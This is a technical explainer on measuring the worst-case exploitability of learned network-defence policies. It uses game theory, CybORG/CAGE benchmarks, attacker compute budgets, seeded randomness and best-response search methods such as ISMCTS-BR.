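# Assuring learned security policies before deployment against a worst-case attacker with limited compute

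## What is a learned security policy, and how is its worst case defined?

A learned security policy is a rule for defending a computer system, produced by training rather than written by experts. It takes what the defender has observed so far, such as alerts, logs and the results of earlier checks, and returns an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Possible actions include inspecting a machine, wiping it or doing nothing. The rule is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. During training, a program tries actions in a simulated environment, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more over the long run.

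Hand-written rules can handle known attacks, but somebody has to configure them. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) argues that manual configuration cannot keep pace with the growing complexity of IT systems. Learned defenders would fill this gap, but *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) reported that nobody was using them in practice.

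Before letting such a policy defend a network, the network's owner wants to know how badly it can perform. Testing it against a few attack programs measures only its performance against those programs, but a real intruder can search for an attack that works well against this particular policy. Game theory has exact terms for this worst case.

### A defender in a simulated network

Much of the research uses CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator in which a defending program ("blue") and an attacking program ("red") act on a model of a computer network. The scenarios come from a series of public competitions, the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation). The first two challenges involve a single defender, and the third and fourth involve a team of defenders (*CybORG++*, 2024). *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025)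 calls CAGE 2, from 2022, the most popular benchmark for learned defenders.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the CAGE 2 scenario, in which a small company network supports a factory. One subnet holds user machines, a second holds the servers behind them, and a third holds the operational server that has to stay up. The attacker starts each run with full control of one user machine, which it cannot lose. It then discovers other machines, scans them for services, exploits a weakness, gains administrator access, and moves on until it can disrupt the operational server.

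At each time step the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which pair a type of action with a target machine. *Monitor* sweeps the whole network and *Analyse* examines one machine. Decoys are fake services that waste the attacker's time. *Remove* evicts an attacker who has not yet gained administrator access, while *Restore* resets the machine and works even after the attacker has gained it. (Some other training environments also let the defender isolate a host or block an address.) A perfect score is zero. At each step the defender loses 0.1 points for every user machine the attacker fully controls, except the first, and 1 point for every server the attacker fully controls. It also loses 1 point for using *Restore* and 10 points if the attacker disrupts the operational server.

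The defender does not see the true state of the network. By default it receives two fields per machine, one for recent activity (nothing, a scan or an exploit) and one for how far the machine seems compromised. By design, these fields reveal every attacker action, though *CybORG++* reports a bug that hid some exploits. Real monitoring misses far more. When Oesch and colleagues used detection rates they considered realistic, a new session opened by the attacker raised an alert only 5% of the time.

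Game theorists call this a partially observed game. In Hammar's version the defender sees only alerts and its own past actions, while the attacker also sees the true state and what the defender did. A defender strategy is then a function from the history of observations to actions. One can compress the history into a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the network, and update it with Bayes' rule at every step:

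b′(s′) ∝ z(o | s′) · Σₛ Σₐ b(s) · π(a | b, s) · f(s′ | s, d, a)

Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one, d is the defender's action and a the attacker's, f is the chance that the network moves from state s to s′, and z is the chance of seeing alert o in state s′. The formula also includes π, the attacker's strategy, because the defender cannot interpret an alert without assuming something about how the attacker behaves. A policy trained against only one kind of attacker may therefore misinterpret alerts as well as choose the wrong response.

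### The two-server game

A much smaller game shows how to define the worst case. Each night the defender inspects one of two servers, A or B, and the attacker raids one. The attacker gains 3 from raiding A and 1 from raiding B, but nothing if the defender inspects the same server.

| Attacker's gain | Attacker raids A | Attacker raids B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender inspects B | 3 | 0 |

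The game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. This is a cautious modelling choice for real intruders, because an intruder with some other goal, such as stealing one file, does no more damage on the defender's scale than one who sets out to maximise that damage.

If the defender always inspects A, the attacker raids B and takes 1 every night. If the defender always inspects B, the attacker raids A and takes 3. The defender does better with a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability of inspecting A. Raiding A then yields 3(1 − p) on average, and raiding B yields p. The attacker will choose the raid with the larger yield, so the defender wants to make that yield as small as possible. As p rises, the yield from A falls and the yield from B grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when 3(1 − p) = p, which gives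 p = 3/4. Either raid then yields 0.75 on average.

The attacker can make the same calculation. If it raids A with probability q, it expects 1 − q when the defender inspects A and 3q when the defender inspects B. These are equal at q = 1/4, where the attacker again expects 0.75. It raids the less valuable server three nights in four because the defender is usually at the other one. The defender can hold the attacker to 0.75 and the attacker can guarantee itself 0.75, so the game value is 0.75. The pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a solution, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts.

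The description so far doesn't specify who moves first. A deployed policy is closer to what economists call a Stackelberg game, where one side commits to a strategy and the other studies it before replying. Security researchers have also used this model outside computing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) cites ARMOR, a system at Los Angeles International Airport in which the defender commits to a randomised plan. In a zero-sum game, committing first does not increase the defender's loss, provided that the attacker learns the probabilities and not the outcome of the draw. An attacker who knows that p is 3/4 still gets only 0.75. An attacker who can see each evening which server the defender has picked will raid the other one, so the defender can do no better than always inspect A and lose 1. Keeping the draw secret therefore reduces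 the defender's loss by 0.25 a night.

### Exploitability

Suppose now that training has produced a policy that inspects A with probability 0.6. It is not a silly policy, since it favours the more valuable server. But raiding A yields 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and raiding B yields 0.6. The attacker's best response, meaning the strategy that gains most against this one policy, is to raid A every night. It earns 1.2 where optimal defence would have allowed 0.75. The difference is the policy's exploitability:

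1.2 − 0.75 = 0.45

In general, write u(π, α) for the attacker's expected gain when the defender plays policy π and the attacker plays strategy α, and v for the game value. Then

exploitability(π) = maxₐ u(π, α) − v, the maximum running over every attacker strategy α.

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses this form. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) give a matching definition from the other player's side in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*. This quantity can never be negative, because no defender policy holds a best-responding attacker below the game value. The policy is optimal when the quantity is zero.

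In the two-server game, exploitability is 3(0.75 − p) when p is below 3/4 and p − 0.75 when p is above it. Defending the valuable server too rarely therefore increases exploitability three times as much as defending it too often by the same margin. Two policies whose probabilities are equally far from the optimum can thus differ greatly in exploitability.

Many published exploitability figures average over both players. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) adds up the shortfall of each side's policy and divides by the number of players. The two game values cancel, so nobody needs to know them. Poker researchers get the same benefit by letting the players swap seats. But the result describes a pair of policies. An operator asking about the defender alone still needs the game value, or at least a bound on it, and Johanson and colleagues regard the value as intractable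 to compute in large games. The first term, the most that an attacker can take from this policy, is well defined without the game value. It may be the more useful number for deciding whether to deploy, while exploitability shows how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided.

### Why an average score says little about the worst case

The CAGE competitions run each defender against attackers that follow fixed scripts, so they do not measure any of this. In CAGE 2, B-line is given the network layout and heads straight for the operational server, Meander explores subnet by subnet and takes over everything on the way, and Sleep does nothing. CAGE 1 used the same three scripts at three episode lengths and averaged the nine results into one score.

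Three similar scripts in the two-server game would be one that always raids A, one that always raids B, and one that never raids. Against a defender who inspects A with probability p, their average gain is (3(1 − p) + p + 0)/3, or 1 − 2p/3. The learned policy with p = 0.6 concedes 0.6 on this measure, which looks better than the game value, although its true worst case is 1.2. The optimal policy concedes 0.5. The defender who always inspects A would win the competition with an average of 0.33, although an attacker who notices the habit can gain 1 every night by raiding B. If the test used only the script that raids A, this defender would concede nothing.

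Results from the actual competitions suggest that this problem is not limited to toy examples. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the entry that won CAGE 1. It had two specialist defenders, one trained against each active script. The B-line specialist scored −10.80 against B-line but −61.05 against Meander. The Meander specialist scored −7.06 against Meander but −38.52 against B-line. The full entry added a trained controller that predicts at each step which attacker is present and selects the matching specialist. It scored −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander.

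That is a good result against two known attackers, but it is hard to conclude more from it. The controller trained on the same two scripts that it later faced, as *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) points out in its review, and the range of attacks in the environment was narrow. An attacker could trouble such a controller by changing behaviour partway through. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2026) describes a script that starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps. But this attacker is also scripted, and its script was not written to exploit any particular defender's weaknesses.

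The CAGE 2 entries show the same sensitivity in both directions. In 100-step runs reported by Kiely and colleagues, one entry lost about 17 points against B-line and about 58 against Meander, while another lost about 54 against B-line and 29 against Meander. No entry came first in every trial. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) likewise found that the best of its three defenders against the baseline attacker was not the best against a stealthy one. If rankings change this much between two scripted attackers, there is little reason to trust them against an attacker who chooses its actions freely.

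Poker allows a direct check, because Johanson and colleagues computed exact best responses to programs entered in a 2010 computer poker competition. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat one rival by 3 units and another by 9, so all three look about equally good by these results. Their exploitabilities were 300 for Rockhopper, 135 for the first rival and 399 for the second. For scale, a strong professional aims to win 50, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

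Timbers and colleagues found a starker case in Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game, where a program trained by a standard reinforcement learning method did no better in the worst case than a player who picks every action uniformly at random. The program lost only 0.72 per game to a strong opponent, but the exact best responses, summed over both seats, took 4.78 from it. They took 4.74 from the random player.

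Each test against a scripted attacker gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the best response gains at least as much as the scripted attacker does. The largest loss in any single test is a better lower bound than the average. Assurance needs an upper bound, which neither figure provides.

### From two servers to a network

Exploitability can be defined the same way for a real network, but it cannot be calculated the same way. Part of the difficulty is that the best response belongs to an opponent who knows the policy completely and has unlimited time to think, and no intruder fits that description. Johanson and colleagues doubted that anyone without advance knowledge of the full strategy could win the 135 units from their least exploitable program. A worst case that ignores the attacker's limits may lead testers to reject policies that would be safe enough in use, but a real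 attacker might exceed any limit the tester assumes.

The next step is to find the attacker's best response to the policy. With two servers, this means comparing two raids. Two-player limit hold'em, by contrast, has about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states, and Johanson and colleagues estimated that visiting each one would take ten years at three billion states a second. They cut this to about a day on 72 processors by exploiting the structure of poker. For a network defender, the usual substitute is to train an attacker against the policy and measure how much it gains. That gain is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the trained attacker may have missed a better attack.

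The last difficulty is that a fixed policy, one whose parameters do not change after release, cannot correct its own probabilities, although it can still react to alerts and choose at random. The defender who inspects A six nights in ten will keep doing so after the attacker has worked this out, and will lose 1.2 a night on average for as long as the policy is in use.

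## What does "worst case" mean when the attacker's compute is limited?

No real intruder is all-knowing like the opponent used to measure exploitability, so the natural next step is to limit the attacker and look for the worst case within those limits. The limits need to be chosen carefully because an attacker can be short of several things besides compute, and a claim that limits only compute may not restrict the attacker at all.

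### The attacker budget

The attacker budget is the full set of limits that a tester assumes. It has at least four parts.

| Limit | What it restricts | How an attacker might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the attacker sees of the network, the policy and the policy's random choices | Steal the policy's parameters, or recruit an insider |
| Training compute | Computation spent on finding an attack | Copy an attack that somebody else found |
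| Run-time compute | Computation spent on choosing each move during the attack | Work out the replies in advance, or move slowly |
| Attempts and queries | Live tries against the defended system, or requests that reveal how the policy responds | Practise on a copy |

A tester can give the attacker full information and still limit its compute. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the intruder sees the true state and the defender's past actions, as in Hammar's earlier game. The paper gives three reasons: the assumption fits insider attacks, nobody generally knows what information an attacker has, and the game becomes easier to solve. An intruder who sees all of this may still lack the compute to turn it into a good attack.

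An attacker with almost no compute can also gain more than the game value. In the two-server game, this happens if the attacker sees each evening where the defender has gone. Against the defender's optimal policy, it then gains 1 on three nights in four and 3 on the other, for an average of 1.5, twice the game value.

An attacker can also substitute one resource for another. With a stolen copy of the policy, it can practise offline as often as its compute allows, so it no longer needs live attempts that might raise an alarm. Cryptographers have long stated limits on time and queries separately. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) gives a typical claim, that an attacker limited to 2¹⁰⁰ bit operations and 2⁵⁰ message blocks cannot break a message authentication method with probability above 2⁻²⁰. A system's owner can limit how much data an attacker sees under one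 key, but not how many computers the attacker buys. A claim about a learned security policy could likewise state the attacker's budget and maximum gain.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Some researchers model a limited attacker by predicting its mistakes. In a quantal response model, the attacker chooses better options more often. If option i is worth vᵢ to the attacker, it picks that option with probability proportional to exp(λvᵢ). At λ = 0 it chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows it approaches a best response. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2016), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, analyse a version that weighs several features of each target, including how well the defender covers it. They fit such models to poaching data from a Ugandan national park and to data from experiments with human subjects.

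Suppose the attacker in the two-server game follows the simple model with λ = 1. Against the earlier learned policy, which inspects A with probability 0.6, the attacker raids A about 65% of the time and gains 0.99 a night, compared with 1.2 for a best response. A defender who trusted this model would inspect A on about 88% of nights and expect to lose 0.69 a night, which is less than the game value. But an attacker who does not make the predicted mistakes would raid B every night and gain 0.88. The defender would have done better with the optimal policy, which loses 0.75 a night against any attacker.

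Defences computed from accurate predictions of attacks can still perform poorly. Sinha and his co-authors discuss this puzzling finding from earlier research. Their explanation is that the data may record many attacks against only a few defender strategies. The computed defence is then a new strategy, and the data contain little evidence about how attackers would respond to it. The same is true of a newly trained policy when it is first deployed.

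Quantal response is useful for planning against people who will probably keep behaving as they have, but it does not bound what they can do. An attacker with little compute may still make perfect use of whatever it finds.

### Bounded exploitability

To bound ability, the tester has to consider every way of looking for an attack that fits the budget. Call the budget B, and let S(B) be the set of search procedures that stay within all of its limits. A search procedure σ uses whatever access to policy π the budget allows, and returns an attack σ(π). Bounded exploitability is the best average gain among these procedures, minus the game value:

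bounded exploitability(π, B) = max_σ E[u(π, σ(π))] − v, the maximum running over every σ in S(B).

Here u and v are defined as before, and E averages over any random choices in the search. A larger budget only adds procedures to S(B), so the quantity never falls as B grows. In a finite game, it reaches ordinary exploitability once the budget is large enough for the attacker to try every strategy. Unlike ordinary exploitability, it can be negative, because a very weak attacker may not achieve the game value.

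An attacker who does not know how often the defender inspects A can gain more with a larger budget. It watches for some nights, estimates the frequency, and from then on raids whichever server looks more profitable. Against the policy with p = 0.6, it gains an average of 0.84 a night after one night of watching, about 1.00 after five and about 1.16 after 25. The excess over the game value of 0.75 is 0.09, 0.25 and 0.41, which approaches the policy's exploitability of 0.45.

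*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018) defines a similar idea, the resource-bounded best response, for neural networks that train against each other. This is a strategy that does at least as well as any other the player could compute with its resources. When both players can compute responses within ε of the true best, the resulting equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies.

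The budget should set numerical limits on resources such as processor-hours and queries. Theorists often use a looser limit called polynomial time, which requires only that running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under that limit there may be no best attacker. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) describes a game in which a player tries to recover a secret from its encoded version. Whatever the player does, it could improve its chances by making a few more guesses and still run in polynomial time. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) notes the same difficulty for cryptographic problems generally. Theorists can often avoid it by ignoring negligible gains. With a numerical cap on program length and running time, only finitely many programs qualify, so one of them must be the best.

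### The hard-coded-attack problem

The definition above has a serious flaw. The attacker who watched for 25 nights gained 1.16, but S(B) also contains the procedure "raid A every night", which gains 1.2 without any watching or calculation. The policy's bounded exploitability is therefore 0.45 at every budget, even one close to zero.

The same thing happens with any fixed policy known in advance. Some attack is best against it, and some search procedure just prints that attack. The procedure needs no training compute or queries, so limits on these exclude no attacks. A limit on run-time compute or program length still excludes attacks that are inherently long or slow to carry out, but not a short attack that is very hard to discover. The B-line script from the CAGE challenges already has the network layout written into it, and a script that also included a particular policy's weak spot might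 not be any longer.

Cryptographers encountered the problem in hash functions, which map data of any length to a short string of fixed length. A good hash function should make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same output. But collisions must exist, because there are more possible inputs than outputs. Rogaway (2007) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that there is therefore always a short, fast program with a collision "hardwired in" that simply prints it, even if nobody knows how to write that program. The hash function's security depends on nobody knowing a collision, and a definition that considers all possible programs doesn't take that into account.

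The two established ways to repair such a definition are to add randomness to the defence and to restrict the claim to known methods of attack.

#### Drawing part of the defence at random

Cryptographic definitions usually fix the attacker's program first and then draw a key at random. The attacker may have anything it likes written into its program, but its author could not have known which key would come up. For a security policy with a randomly drawn part k, the definition becomes

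max_σ E_k[u(π_k, σ(π_k))] − v, with k drawn after the choice of σ.

Suppose that the two-server defender tosses a coin once, before deployment, to decide whether to inspect A with probability 0.6 or 0.9 for as long as the policy is in use. An attacker who always raids A gains 1.2 or 0.3, and one who always raids B gains 0.6 or 0.9. Both average 0.75, so no attack written in advance beats the game value. An attacker who learns the result of the toss averages 1.05, so searching can again increase the attacker's gain, and the budget limits how much searching the attacker can do.

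The repair weakens the claim, which now concerns an average over the draw. If the coin flip gives 0.6, the deployed policy still loses 1.2 to anyone who happens to raid A every night. The draw must also actually happen. Rogaway considers treating a constant inside SHA-1, a widely used hash function, as its key, but objects that the designers never said they had picked the constant at random.

He adds that a method for finding collisions with SHA-1's actual constant would probably work with other constants too. Learned policies may have a similar problem. Retraining a network from a different random start changes its parameters, but an attack on one copy may still work on the others. Testers would have to check that a new random start changes what the attacker needs to know.

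Even drawing a secret key at random does not remove every advantage that an attacker can hard-code. Bernstein and Lange study attacks on AES, the standard cipher, which uses such a key. They describe a program that encrypts two fixed values, hashes the results with an older hash function and outputs a single bit. It distinguishes AES from a truly random scrambling with an advantage that is almost certainly above 2⁻⁸⁰, which is tiny but far larger than 2⁻¹²⁸. Appending the right short string before hashing would increase the advantage, and that string can be written into the program. The same string would work across the whole range of keys, so drawing the key after the program is written does not help.

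Bernstein and Lange argue that, with more elaborate precomputation, highly successful attacks exist on several standard systems that take far fewer than the 2¹²⁸ steps cryptographers usually assume. They stress that users needn't worry, because finding these attacks would take far more computation than conventional attacks do. The fault lies in definitions that count the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it. They prefer to correct this by measuring computation as hardware area multiplied by time, and by requiring that attacks be constructive. They recommend against simply switching to definitions based on families of problems of growing size.

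#### Naming the attack methods

The other repair limits the claim to methods the tester names, such as particular training algorithms with stated settings, rather than all possible attackers. The tester reports the most that any of these methods gained within the budget. A hard-coded attack isn't a problem here, because it isn't on the list unless somebody has found it.

This is easy to measure, but it doesn't protect against methods missing from the list. A policy that has withstood every known training algorithm may fail against one published the next month. The result also depends on how well the testers ran each method.

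Rogaway has a stronger version for cryptography. His theorems state that anyone who knows how to break a particular protocol also knows how to find a collision in a particular hash function, and the proof must give the conversion explicitly. Confidence in the protocol then rests on years of failed attempts to find collisions, so nobody needs to list the ways of attacking the protocol itself. Learned policies generally have no such well-studied problem to rely on, although cryptographic hardness can sometimes provide a bound for part of a defence.

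### Costly to find, cheap to copy

The hard-coded attack in the formal argument can also arise in practice. Suppose one group spends a large sum training an attacker against a widely used policy, a cost that researchers have measured for Go programs, and then publishes the result. Everyone else can now download the best known attack and run it at little cost, without searching for it themselves.

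When a policy is deployed in many places, attackers can share what they find, so the relevant training budget is closer to the combined budget of everyone who might search for an attack and share it. If a thousand groups can each use 100 processor-hours and pool their results, a test that used 100 processor-hours was about a thousand times too small. The rewards also add up across deployments, so an attack that isn't worth developing against one network may be worth developing against ten thousand with the same weakness.

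Attackers of different sites can pool what they learn from querying a policy the sites share, but each attacker's attempts still have to get past the alarms at its own target. The budget should therefore specify which resources attackers can share.

### A schedule generated from a seed

The two-server game can show a case where the attacker's compute limit matters. Software that follows a mixed strategy usually takes its random choices from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random string (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose the defender uses the optimal probability of 3/4 and generates the whole inspection schedule from one seed, and the attacker knows the generator but not the seed.

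An attacker that recovers the seed knows where the defender will be every night and gains 1.5 on average, compared with about 0.75, whatever it does, if it cannot predict the schedule. A raid yields nothing only when the defender was at the same server, so the attacker can learn the defender's choice from each raid while still earning 0.75 on average.

*Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) describes how to use such evidence in a similar game, in which each player picks heads or tails and one of them wins if the picks match. The attacking player lists every possible seed and works out the moves each would produce. After each round, it crosses out the seeds that don't fit the opponent's move, then bets on the next move that most of the remaining seeds would produce. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the paper proves that this method gains an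 average of at least γ per round over n rounds against an opponent with fewer than n(1 − γ) random bits.

The length of the seed determines how many nights the attacker needs. A choice made with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 carries

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits of information,

so each observed night reveals at most 0.81 bits about the seed. A 20-bit seed takes at least 20/0.81, or about 25 nights, to identify. In practice the attacker needs slightly longer. If different seeds produce unrelated schedules, about eight wrong ones will on average still fit after 25 nights, and fewer than one after 30. There are only about a million seeds to try, which is a trivial job for a laptop. Over a year, an attacker who spends 30 nights on this and then raids the unguarded server collects about 525, while a truly random schedule would have conceded about 274.

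About 158 nights contain enough information to identify a 128-bit seed, so an attacker who has watched for half a year may well have all the evidence it needs. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible seeds, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take roughly 10¹⁹ years. The attacker would eventually gain 1.5 a night with unlimited compute, as it does against the 20-bit seed, but it gains about 0.75 with any feasible amount, provided that it has no faster method than exhaustive search.

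That proviso matters because a badly designed generator may have a shortcut. Budinich and Fortnow show that short seeds can be enough against polynomial-time players if and only if one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nobody has proved that any exist. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) extend the negative half of this result to all repeated two-player zero-sum games. They show that without one-way functions, an efficient attacker could always gain something extra from a defender who uses too few random bits, but they don't establish how much.

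Hubáček and colleagues also show that, to protect against an unlimited attacker, the defender needs as much fresh randomness each round as the optimal strategy uses. In the two-server game this is 0.81 bits a night, or about 296 bits a year, which is easy to collect from a hardware source. A network defender that makes random choices every few seconds would need a steady supply of random bits.

The defender can also choose the seed's length to suit the attacker's assumed compute budget. Budinich and Fortnow show that, under plausible assumptions, the length need only grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds if the opponent's running time has a fixed cap and the defender can run for longer than that. But an attacker with more time than the designer assumed could break the schedule.

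Hard-coded attacks also remain a problem. For any 128-bit seed, some program with that seed written into it gains 1.5 from the first night. The bound holds because the defender draws the seed after the attacker's program exists and then keeps it secret. If a vendor ships the same seed to every customer, one leak exposes them all. Separate 20-bit seeds would not help much, since an attacker could store all million schedules in a table once and look up each new customer's, which separate 128-bit seeds would prevent.

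The seed hides the defender's random choices from the attacker but does not correct the probabilities used to make them, so the policy with p = 0.6 still loses 1.2 a night.

### When computation has a price

Economists and computer scientists also model limited compute by charging for it. In an example from *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), a player sees a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime, winning $2 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or decline to answer and take $1. Under standard game theory, the player should work out the answer, however large the number. If computing is charged for, a sensible player declines when working out the answer costs more than the extra $1 earned by getting it right.

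In Halpern and Pass's framework, each player chooses a program instead of a strategy, and the payoff depends both on what the programs do and on how much computation they use. A set of programs is in equilibrium if no player could get a higher payoff by switching programs. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this a computational Nash equilibrium and suggest it for security games, where both attackers and defenders have to account for the computation they use. Hubáček and colleagues use the same name for an older idea, due to Dodis, Halevi and Rabin. In that version, the amount of computation does not affect the payoff, but players are strictly limited to efficient strategies and ignore negligible gains.

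The seeded schedule illustrates the difference. Suppose recovering a seed takes 30 nights of observation and costs the attacker 100 in computing, in the same units as its gains. If the seed stays in use for a year, the attacker gains an extra 0.75 on each of the remaining 335 nights, or about 251, which is more than the search costs. If the defender draws a new seed every 90 nights, each search brings in only 45, so a profit-seeking attacker would not search. Under an analysis based on costs, the schedule is then safe. But a hard budget of 100 also includes an attacker willing to search at a loss, who can still take 1.5 a night for two-thirds of the time.

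When a charge for computation is subtracted from the attacker's payoff, the defender does not receive it, so the game is no longer zero-sum. It then no longer has a single value that each side can guarantee, and it may not have an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass show that rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium when the charge is higher for random play than for fixed play. A player who randomises could do better by switching to a fixed move that does at least as well against the opponent and carries a lower charge, but no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to the two-server game. Halpern and Pass also prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, one of which is that randomising carries no charge.

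Halpern and Pass's basic model doesn't count the effort players spend working out which program is best. They consider this appropriate when players have enough experience to know how all the programs behave. But an attacker facing a newly released policy may spend most of its effort finding the attack. Their framework can include the effort of searching for a new strategy, but the analyst then has to estimate it.

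A tester can still use prices to help choose the budget, by estimating how much a profit-seeking attacker would be willing to spend. A government-backed group might spend far more than it could recover from the target, so an assurance claim that covers such a group needs a budget based on what the group can afford.

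## How does training an attacker estimate exploitability?

To measure a policy's exploitability, a tester has to find the attack that gains the most against it. This is easier than solving the whole game because the tester has the policy and can check how it would respond to any move. The tester can train an attacker by reinforcement learning, much as the defender was trained.

### The defender becomes part of the environment

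Against the learned policy that inspects server A with probability 0.6, the attacker has two options with fixed odds. Raiding A yields 3 with probability 0.4, and raiding B yields 1 with probability 0.6. A learning program can try both repeatedly, keep a running average of the reward from each, and settle on A, which has the higher average. The averages stay valid because the defender's policy doesn't change during training.

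On a network, the defender's next move also depends on what it has seen. Let m be its memory, meaning all past alerts and its own past actions, and let s be the true state of the network. If the attacker takes action a, the chance that the defender takes action d, the network moves to state s′ and the defender receives alert o is

π(d | m) · f(s′ | s, d, a) · z(o | s′).

Here π is the defender's policy, and f and z are the transition and alert probabilities introduced earlier. The defender then adds d and o to its memory. The tester can simulate all three factors, and none of them changes as the attacker learns. The attacker is therefore the only remaining decision-maker, so standard reinforcement learning applies. Timbers and colleagues explain that the optimal policy in this single-player environment is exactly a best response. In a finite game, at least one best response is deterministic,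 so the tester doesn't need to search mixed strategies.

The difficulty of the attacker's problem depends on what it can see. If it sees both s and m, as in Hammar's game, its best move depends only on their current values. An outside intruder usually can't see the alerts, so the problem becomes partially observed, and the attacker has to infer what the defender has probably noticed. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) addresses the same difficulty for a defender learning against a fixed attacker. It simplifies the problem by assuming that the defender can eventually work out the true state from its observations.

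### Exact answers in small games

In a small game, the tester can compute the best response by working backwards from the end. Wherever the attacker has to move, several full states h may fit its observations I. The computation weights each state by its probability under the known policy, averages the value of each action over them, and keeps the largest average:

V(I) = maxₐ Σₕ P(h | I, π) · V(h, a),

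where V(h, a) is the attacker's expected gain if it takes action a in state h and plays as well as possible afterwards. The attacker has to choose one action for all the states that it cannot tell apart.

Computing the best response exactly is by far the best method where it is feasible. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues computed an exact best response in 30 microseconds, while their learned version took 150 seconds, five million times as long. Johanson and colleagues made the exact computation possible in two-player limit hold'em by going through the public events (the bets and the shared cards) only once. At each point they tracked the probabilities of all the hands the opponent might hold, instead of visiting every pair of hands separately.

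Limit hold'em has roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, but no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go about 10¹⁷⁰, which is too many to compute exploitability exactly. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* that games based on realistic network models also cannot be written in closed form, so the only way to learn what a pair of policies is worth is to run both in the simulator.

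### Local best response

In 2016, Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling proposed local best response, a method for poker that needs less computation. The attacking program uses the known policy to track how likely each of the opponent's possible hands is. For each bet it could make now, it calculates how often the policy would fold. It assumes that after any other reply both players will check or call until the hand ends, and picks the bet with the highest expected gain. The method runs fast and takes little code.

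The results depend heavily on which bets the tester allows. Against Slumbot, a strong no-limit program, local best response with 56 bet sizes won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand. When the testers forced it to check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 3,763. Restricting a true best response can never increase its gain, so the unrestricted version must have been using poor actions. The assumption about checking and calling is presumably least accurate early in a hand, when most of the betting is still to come. In another case that Timbers and colleagues cite, changing the permitted bets moved the result against one fixed policy from a loss of 867 to a gain of 46. Both are valid lower bounds on what a best response would gain, but the negative one reveals no weakness in the policy.

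### Learning the best response

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific assumption with a neural network that learns how good each position is for the attacker. Their five-step algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, adapts the search method of AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

1. The program lists the hidden states that fit the attacker's observations, calculates the exact probability of each from the known policy, and draws one at random.
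2. It plays the game forward from that state in simulation. On the defender's turns it takes an action from the defender's policy. On the attacker's turns it chooses the action with the highest value of Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, p(a) is the probability that the network gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c sets how much the search explores.
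3. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program stops and takes the network's estimate of the result, or the actual result if the game is over. It uses this number to update the averages along the path.
4. After many simulations (800 in the 2020 settings), the attacker makes a move, favouring the actions that the search tried most often.
5. The program trains the network on the games it has played. The network's estimate v should match the final result z, and its probabilities p(a) should match w(a), the share of simulations that went to each action. Training minimises (z − v)² − Σₐ w(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large network weights. The cycle then starts again with the improved network.

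The search keeps one set of averages for all the hidden states that look the same to the attacker. If it chose the best move for each hidden state separately, it would act as if the attacker knew the hidden state, and its gain might exceed that of a true best response. Earlier versions of this search did not converge to a best response, even with unlimited search, because they drew hidden states without the exact probabilities used in the first step.

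The algorithm must be able to query the defender's policy thousands of times per game, in any situation it simulates, and get the probabilities of all the actions, not just the action chosen. It does not need the policy's parameters. If the policy is slow, testers can train a copy that imitates it and query the copy during the search. If the policy returns only single actions, they can estimate the probabilities by repeating each query and counting the actions. These substitutes may weaken the attack, but its measured gain is still a valid lower bound on exploitability as long as the final matches are against the real policy.

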